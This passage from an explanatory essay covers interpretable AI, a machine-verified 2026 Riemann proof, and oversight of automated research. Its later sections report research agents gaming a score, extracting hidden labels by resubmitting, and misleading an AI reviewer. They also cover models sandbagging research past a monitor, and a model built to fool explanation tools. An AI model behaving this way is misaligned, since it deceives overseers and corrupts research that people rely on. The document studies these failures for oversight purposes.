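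The last step matters most because people asked to name a difference between two pictures will usually name one, but a made-up difference wouldn't predict what judges do with defendants the network never saw. Still, the test shows correlation, not causation. Poor grooming might accompany drunkenness or poverty, which a judge could notice in other ways. The two named features also account for only part of what the network detects in the photographs.

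### Which atoms matter

Chemists have used explanations of a predictor to find new drugs. For *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tested about 39,000 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score 12 million other compounds. Further networks predicted which of these compounds would poison human cells.

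The networks' scores for each compound came with no explanation, so the researchers ran a search that removes pieces of a promising molecule and keeps the smallest fragment that the network still scores as active. Compounds that share such a fragment form a candidate class, and the researchers could set aside the classes that resembled known antibiotics. They bought and tested 283 compounds. One of the classes they found kills drug-resistant *Staphylococcus* and reduced infections in mice.

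The explanation turned a list of separate predictions into a claim about a group of molecules, which chemists can test by making more molecules from that group. It identified the fragment but not why the fragment kills bacteria. The researchers needed laboratory experiments to investigate that, and the results suggested that the compounds disturb the gradient of charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane.

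### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters some of what the program had learned.

Researchers looked for concepts in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. A candidate concept was a weighted sum of a few of the network's numbers that was higher along the chosen line. Of the many candidates this produced, they kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions and then use to choose better moves in other positions. They also discarded concepts that patterns from human games could express equally well.

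Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions with the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, though by different amounts. This is close to Michie's test of ultra-strong learning, with the grandmasters as the students. But only four players took part, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice may account for some of the gain.

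The concepts had no names, so the grandmasters learned them from examples instead of definitions, as people learn much of chess. Afterwards, they described the ideas in their own terms. Being able to find the right move is only part of comprehension, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters could also say where a concept should fail.

### Microscope AI

Some AI safety researchers would like to use powerful AI mainly by extracting what it has learned. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary of the views of Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. Developers would train a model to predict a body of data and never let it act in the world. People would examine it with interpretability tools, learn what it had discovered, and use the knowledge themselves. Olah compares such a model to a microscope, because people use it to see things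 they couldn't see otherwise.

This approach is attractive for safety because an AI agent with bad goals can do harm through its actions, whereas a model that people only examine has far fewer opportunities to do so. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger adds that developers should also use the interpretability tools to check that the model isn't pursuing goals of its own when it makes predictions.

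One main objection is that agents can do jobs directly, so a company that only studies its models would probably earn less and move more slowly than its competitors. The other is that the proposal depends on tools that can extract most of what a very large model knows, and Schut and colleagues needed a large research project to pass on a few ideas about chess.

### When the explanation doesn't match the model

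Many post-hoc explanations are not faithful, meaning that they don't describe what the model computes. Rudin argues that no simple explanation of a complicated model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are.

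Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested methods that are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a network's answer. They replaced some of the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. With some popular methods, the highlighted areas hardly changed. Those methods had mostly been tracing edges in the image, which looked convincing because objects have edges.

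Someone can also design a model to mislead such methods. A method called LIME explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the case, measuring how the model's predictions change, and fitting a simple formula to the results. Dylan Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built a model that predicted rearrest from race alone for real defendants but switched to an irrelevant variable for artificial cases like those LIME generates. LIME then reported that the model relied on the irrelevant variable.

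An unfaithful explanation is dangerous for someone who has to decide whether to trust the predictor, but it can be harmless or even better for someone who wants a theory. The dark matter formula didn't match its network on dense halos, and the formula was closer to the truth. Lemos and colleagues' law of gravity disagreed slightly with its network, again because the network was wrong. A theory has to agree with nature, so an explanation that has only been compared with the predictor is still a guess about the world. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested their names on judges, Wong and colleagues their fragments on bacteria, and Agrawal and colleagues their rules on new people.

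### Ideas people didn't already have

A harder limit is that people tend to find what they already have words or symbols for. According to Soelistyo and Lowe's formula, dividing cells have smaller and more elongated chromatin, which biologists already knew. They chose a well-understood problem to test the method, but this also made it easy to recognize what the four numbers meant. Lemos and colleagues found a force because they had designed their model to include one. Gambhir and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods usually do no more than make a model interpretable, and that people still have to connect what they find with what their field knows.

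Using a language model as the interpreter doesn't remove the limit, because the model learned from the same literature. Jagadish and colleagues tested AutoCog on simulated people who followed strange strategies. It found some of them, such as alternating between the options, within five rounds. For two others, including one that goes against the majority of the experts, it needed 20 rounds to find theories that behaved similarly. The researchers attribute the delay to a bias towards well-known theories, which enough data can overcome.

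AlphaZero's chess concepts are the best evidence that people can learn ideas they had no word for. The grandmasters who studied them already knew chess extremely well and could check a move by playing on, which helped. Olah expects models' internal concepts to become clearer to people as models improve, then more alien once models use ideas that people don't have. If so, extracting those concepts would get harder when people had the most to learn from them.

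Even a perfect extraction can only recover what the predictor contains. A network trained in 1900 on the light from hot bodies might have learned the spectrum accurately, and symbolic regression might have extracted Planck's formula from the network. But the network could have predicted every measurement without representing the idea that energy comes in fixed portions. Planck reached that idea by trying to derive the formula from the rest of physics, which was not in the network's training data.

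## What happens when a result is certain but nobody understands it?

Unlike an accurate predictor, a correct formal proof must include every step of the reasoning, from the axioms to the theorem, but people can still fail to understand it. In November 2026, mathematicians received a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject. Within a day they were sure it was right, though nobody could explain why the theorem was true. A proof is not a theory of data, but this is an unusually clear example of certainty without understanding, because computers had verified the proof.

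### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros determine how far the primes stray from a smooth formula for their number. Up to a million million, for example, the standard formula is off by 38,263. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is at most about 1.1 million, and that it grows only a little faster than the square root however far one counts.

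On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalization to a family of related functions. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it only as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

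No readable paper came with the proof. Alpöge said at the time that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he called the number a "joke" on X, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Neither figure shows how long a readable proof would have to be. Alpöge wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway and had deliberately made the document long, adding, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

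### Four checks

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, certified that Alpöge's proof was correct. It answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out earlier that month in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

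**Is the statement right?** Buzzard points out that somebody might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers with *n* at least 3". That statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already contained one that experts had examined. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is harder to check. The company Axiom recently formalized it, and the definitions in the statement take about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

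Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling it takes powerful hardware. When Buzzard compiled Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory and he had to borrow one with 500 gigabytes.

**Does it prove that statement?** If a library's definitions were changed, a theorem with a famous name could prove something trivial. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

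**Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug.

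Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, then built a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that the worry about AI agents secretly exploiting such bugs was theoretical, since he had seen no agent do it unasked. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). This is a little circular, but con-leche, the official kernel and several checkers written by other people in other languages all accepted the Riemann proof, so an error would have to get past all of them.

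None of these checks required anybody to follow the argument. A map of the code in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two short files contain everything Alpöge claims to prove. A person can read those and let machines check the other 175,185. The checks don't show which ideas are new, which steps are necessary, or what else the method could prove. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

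A proof can also be readable but uncertain. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### Two weeks of reading

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three new results that day in order of how "digested" they were. A result on frictionless fluids came first because it had a human-readable proof. A result on ordinary fluids came second, with a clear strategy but no proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. Alpöge had worked on all three with a great deal of help from AI, so using AI doesn't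 by itself make a proof unreadable.

People soon worked out the overall plan of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps it in 14 components. The plan relies on the fact that a suitably weighted count of the primes is a smooth curve plus waves that come from the zeros. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like x^β. If every zero has real part ½, the waves grow like √x. Up to a constant factor, a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave about 16 times that high at x = 10¹², and about 250 times at x = 10²⁴. The proof then goes as follows:

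1. Show that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x, on ranges of *x* as far out as you like.
2. Conclude that no zero has a real part above ½, because its wave would eventually break the limit. An upper limit is enough, since a wave that swings down also swings up.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which step 2 has ruled out.

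Mathematicians understand steps 2 and 3 well. The difficulty is in step 1, where the proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For x = 10¹², a chain has about a million lifts. The step also draws on several other large theories in number theory.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which serves the same purpose as step 1, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The theorem isn't in doubt, because the Lean proof is complete, but the guide doesn't fully explain why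 the inequality holds.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, that is about 1,500 pages, compared with 340,000 for the original. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, Holtz (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. Rubinstein and Holtz both explain how the theorem follows from a bound on the primes, but neither fully proves the bound, which is the hard part.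 Holtz states in the abstract that it is "not derived here".

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had previously accepted a proof too long to check by hand. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time, and many of their colleagues were unhappy that people couldn't check all the cases.

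But people had designed the strategy. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with as few regions as possible. If that map had a region with only three neighbours, shrinking the region to nothing would leave a smaller map, which would need at most four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing region, so the original map wouldn't need five colours after all. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 more complicated patterns and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. Their computer then checked that each pattern leads to the same kind of contradiction.

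A student can learn this plan in an afternoon and say exactly what the computer contributed. In 1976, people lacked confidence that the proof had been checked correctly. Georges Gonthier gave them that confidence in 2005 by formalizing it in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had a checked proof after one day, but they are still working out the central part of the argument.

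### Hundreds of papers at once

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, fewer than half of which included Lean code. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

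Some of the papers with Lean code are less certain than they look. Buzzard counts about 290 theorems that came with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically. McBurnett checked that all the formal proofs were internally consistent, but admits to not understanding any of them.

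A written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem can also be different arguments. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids. Someone who studied the written proof would therefore learn an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

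### From first proof to right proof

Tao had predicted much of this. In an essay based on a lecture he gave in July, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages. The Riemann proof has completed two of them:

| Stage | What it requires | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
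|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody finds a proof | Done |
| Verification | Somebody confirms that it is correct | Done in a day |
| Exposition | The argument is clear to other mathematicians | Partly done |
| Digestion and acceptance | Others absorb it and use it in their own work | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof" | Not begun |

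In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also understood the solution, taught it to students and developed methods that others could use. Mathematicians could therefore reward the first proof and still get most of these other benefits. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If AI systems produce proofs that nobody understands, a count of solved problems no longer measures progress in understanding.

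He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking proofs. Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that people will take on the work of checking a flood of AI-written papers, because it sounds boring rather than prestigious and companies will probably offer to automate it too. Weinreich's example is the Jacobian conjecture, which would have guaranteed that certain polynomial maps can be reversed. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions that people can easily verify by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample,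 but he said it reported explanations he had obtained from AI. Weinreich argues that people come to understand mathematics by writing it themselves, and that if AI does both the proving and the digesting, people only pass on what it produces.

This objection also applies to Rubinstein's guide. But AI help needn't defeat the purpose if a person can explain the argument at the end. As a test of this, Tao suggests the rule of thumb that a result shouldn't be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He also warns that AI-polished writing can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones, so readers don't know where to slow down. Readers can therefore learn very little from a guide that is pleasant to read.

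### Is certainty enough to build on?

Some mathematicians care most about reliability. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres using extensive computation, later led a project to formalize the proof because the referees couldn't fully certify it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. People can build on a reliable theorem without knowing its proof.

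People can use a proven result without understanding its proof, as a test for prime numbers shows. Gary Miller's method from 1976 runs a quick calculation on a number *n* with a series of small numbers called bases. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, any *n* that passes for every base up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 bases. The guarantee depended on an unproved hypothesis for decades, but it no longer does, so a programmer can rely on the test without knowing what a theta lift is.

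But this only helps people who need the statement. In September, shortly before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer to that problem would make little difference to weather forecasting, because people already know from experience what their fluid simulations can do. He had hoped that solving the problem would prepare the next round of progress, and he feared that an AI solution in the wrong form could spoil it as a source of that progress.

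The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) describes proof as giving the highest degree of certainty while also showing why a conclusion is true. It suggests that mathematical organizations could require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, and formal verification where appropriate. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. Alpöge's release met the standard for verification but had no human description of the argument.

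De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something people can share, understand and learn from. By that definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. The definition seems too strong, because it changes what the result is called without making the theorem less certain. Miller's test works whether or not the code counts as a proof.

### What a checker rewards

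A proof checker returns yes or no, without measuring whether people could teach the proof. It gave the same answer for the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line one, so a system rewarded only for passing the checker earns no more for the shorter proof. Alper and colleagues point out that this automatic answer makes mathematics attractive to AI developers, since it provides almost unlimited training feedback without human oversight.

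People can ask for more than a result that passes the checker. In August, Anthropic had taken a different approach to publishing a smaller result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as a paper, Alpöge and another mathematician studied it to see how it related to earlier work, and a third colleague worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean.

A reward could also include the length of the proof. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, attributes complaints about incomprehensible AI proofs partly to critics changing their standards, but suggests measuring comprehensibility by a proof's size relative to a shared library of known results. This applies description length to proofs. A 100-line argument repeated 50 times takes 5,000 lines, but stating it once as a lemma and adding 50 one-line references takes 150. Shortening a proof is safer than simplifying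 an opaque predictor, because the checker can confirm that the new version still proves the same theorem.

The shortest proof isn't necessarily the clearest. Sernau's team also released an edition meant for reading, which is about four times as long as the compact one. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was short enough to check by hand from the start, but mathematicians still wanted to know where it came from. Tao thinks AI will get better at exposition, but that authors and their tools can't optimize for acceptance on their own, because it depends on other mathematicians taking the time to absorb the work.

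## Do readable results make automated research easier to oversee?

A proof checker can certify a theorem that nobody understands, but most research has nothing like a proof checker. Somebody has to look at the evidence and judge whether it supports the claim. When AI systems do the research, this judging is a large part of oversight, which is people's ability to check what an AI system has done, detect errors or bad intent, and correct it. The worry about unreadable research goes like this:

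1. AI systems do a growing share of research, including research on whether AI systems are safe.
2. People have to decide which results to rely on, for instance before a company releases a new model.
3. If people can't follow the work behind a result, they will often miss mistakes in it, or sabotage.
4. People will therefore sometimes rely on bad results, and in safety research this could mean releasing a dangerous system.

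Automated researchers could sabotage their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude models to skew machine-learning research, and the models could do so without arousing the suspicion of a simple AI monitor. The argument also holds if models only make ordinary mistakes.

The argument's weak point is its third premise. People can check AlphaFold's prediction against a measured protein structure without following its calculations. A good test can replace reading, so how much oversight needs readable results depends largely on how often automated research comes with a test that the system can't game.

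### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this, researchers have a weak model label some examples, mistakes included, and train a stronger model on the labels. They want the student to end up better than its teacher, and measure this by the "performance gap recovered":

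PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task about people's preferences between chatbot replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours across all the agents, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas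 and made much less progress.

The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

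The agents also tried to game the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, list several ways:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
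- Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Some changed a single answer, resubmitted and watched the score. If it rose, the new answer was correct. They used this to extract the labels of the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The researchers say they detected and disqualified the offending entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even a score of 0.97 achieved without cheating is partly the result of tuning to the test.

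A harder test set, with questions meant to differ from the training data, did not expose every method that exploited patterns in the data. Those for mathematics and code kept working. Being able to read the mathematics method was more useful here than another score, because anyone who reads it can see that it never consults the teacher and so has nothing to do with supervising a stronger model.

Wen and colleagues could still understand and verify the agents' ideas, which they say took far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. They call one idea alien, though. It scores each training example on four criteria, including whether the teacher's label fits how the strong model internally groups similar examples and whether the teacher is moderately unsure (ideally about 89% confident). The strong model then trains on the top-scoring half. A reader can follow every step, but it is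 harder to say why 89% should be the right number or where the method would stop working.

Anthropic warns that future ideas could become much harder to verify, creating an "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect this to happen if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and suggest training them for legibility as well.

### Sixteen hundred short papers

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper giving its method, reasons and data. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result.

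One AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result their method closed. Scores were averaged over several benchmarks in a way that gave a total of zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for gaming a reward. All ten top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven behaviours for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. However, each researcher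 had only one attempt, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on an audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A company could plausibly use such work to decide whether a model is safe, so the quality of the checks matters.

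An AI reviewer read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of the benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved proposals (some cases fall into two categories). One agent planned to imitate a benchmark and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised methods reached the top three.

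The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only what the reviewer caught, and the reviewer was the same model as the agents. The eight attempts to mislead also show a weakness of written explanations. To get approval, an agent can write a clear and reasonable paper about a method that breaks the rules. In these cases, the evidence of the attempt was in the agents' reasoning, which they had not written for the reviewer.

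The automatic check for side effects was also loose. It was supposed to reject any method that made the model less capable in general, but its tests were so small that it could miss a loss of about 11 points. All ten reported models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix, so a person who reads that far can allow for it.

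### When no score can settle the question

These experiments suited automation because researchers could measure numerically whether a method worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss research that has no such measure. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of it is also systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while judging from a set of honesty tests how a much more capable model will behave in the world is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

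The argument that automated research is hard to oversee doesn't assume that the AI is scheming. If developers train research agents on human approval, the agents will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people don't have.

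Human scientists make serious mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Scientists recover from such errors because they can try again. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, because if they wrongly conclude that a model is safe, a company could deploy it.

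Readable papers would help with several of these problems, but not with the problem of combining evidence that shares a hidden weakness, which the researchers stress. Say ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer who understood every paper perfectly could still be far too confident in the combined conclusion by treating the errors as independent.

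AI agents make hidden overlaps between studies a bigger problem because copies of one model share their training and so probably their blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The developers would score these studies on how well another agent, given only them, could predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden overlaps to account for, though the other agent's success wouldn't prove that a person could understand the new studies.

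### A scientist that only answers questions

Some researchers want to design AI systems so that the part people most need to check is readable from the start. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one such design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions about it without goals of its own.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories, written as statements about causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. It weighs them by fit and brevity, as the Bayesian programs for finding formulas do. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories:

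P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Imagine that two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well. One predicts that a new procedure can't cause an explosion, and the other gives a 10% chance. The system should answer 5%, the average of the two. An ordinary network might fit only the first theory and answer 0%, since the data don't contradict it.

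The separation makes sense because stating how something works is often much easier than working out its consequences. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. People could read the rules without having to interpret the network.

But users would then be relying on an opaque network for the answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that the full reasoning behind many answers will remain uninterpretable, like a physicist's intuition about how water will flow, but they want users to be able to question any part of an explanation in more depth. They also allow that, where no compact theory exists, the world model could propose a specialized machine-learning predictor as a last resort, perhaps something like AlphaFold for protein folding. The design relies mainly on brevity to keep theories readable, although people don't always understand a short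 theory.

A newer version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), ties explanations more closely to answers. It has a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer, which proposes intermediate steps. If someone asks whether a conjecture is true, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the Predictor would assign a probability to each step and use those probabilities in its answer. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities across steps, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should lower the system's score.

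The training data also separate facts from claims. They record a measurement as a fact but a newspaper's statement only as something the newspaper said, and the system has to infer whether the statement is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from repeating what people say or want to hear.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how often training would produce a dangerous Predictor by accident:

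probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, and *C* is the factor by which training might favour them. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured them in a real system. They also haven't specified how to sort facts from claims. The limit doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the researchers concede that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

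Scientist AI gives up some usefulness in return. It is supposed to withhold answers that could do harm. In a made-up example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe works and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer. The Predictor also doesn't act by itself, and the interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that until recently the main practical objection was that the world wants agents. Bengio now thinks an honest predictor could safely direct an agent. Critics reply that the approach may arrive too late to matter. As of 2025, its inventors had tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects with short theories.

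### A model of the world that people can audit

Other proposals let the AI stay opaque but require a readable account of the world it acts in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification if the world model is right.

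A simplified drug pump shows how the parts fit together. An AI system controls the pump and may give a patient up to 10 mg an hour. The world model says that the body clears half of the drug every hour, and the specification says that the amount in the body must never exceed 25 mg. After each dose,

new amount ≤ ½ × old amount + 10

If the old amount is at most 20 mg, so is the new one. A patient who starts with none of the drug can therefore never have more than 20 mg, however the AI chooses its doses, and people can be sure of this without understanding the AI.

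Now suppose the pump is used on a patient with failing kidneys, who clears only a fifth of the drug each hour. At full doses, the amounts in the body after each dose are 10, 18, 24.4 and 29.5 mg, so the fourth dose breaks the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a patient who clears half the drug each hour. No verifier could find this error, because it is in the world model. A doctor who reads "the body clears half every hour" might well ask which patients that is true of.

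Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing only covers conditions similar to the tests, whereas a model of how the system affects the world can cover conditions nobody has tried.

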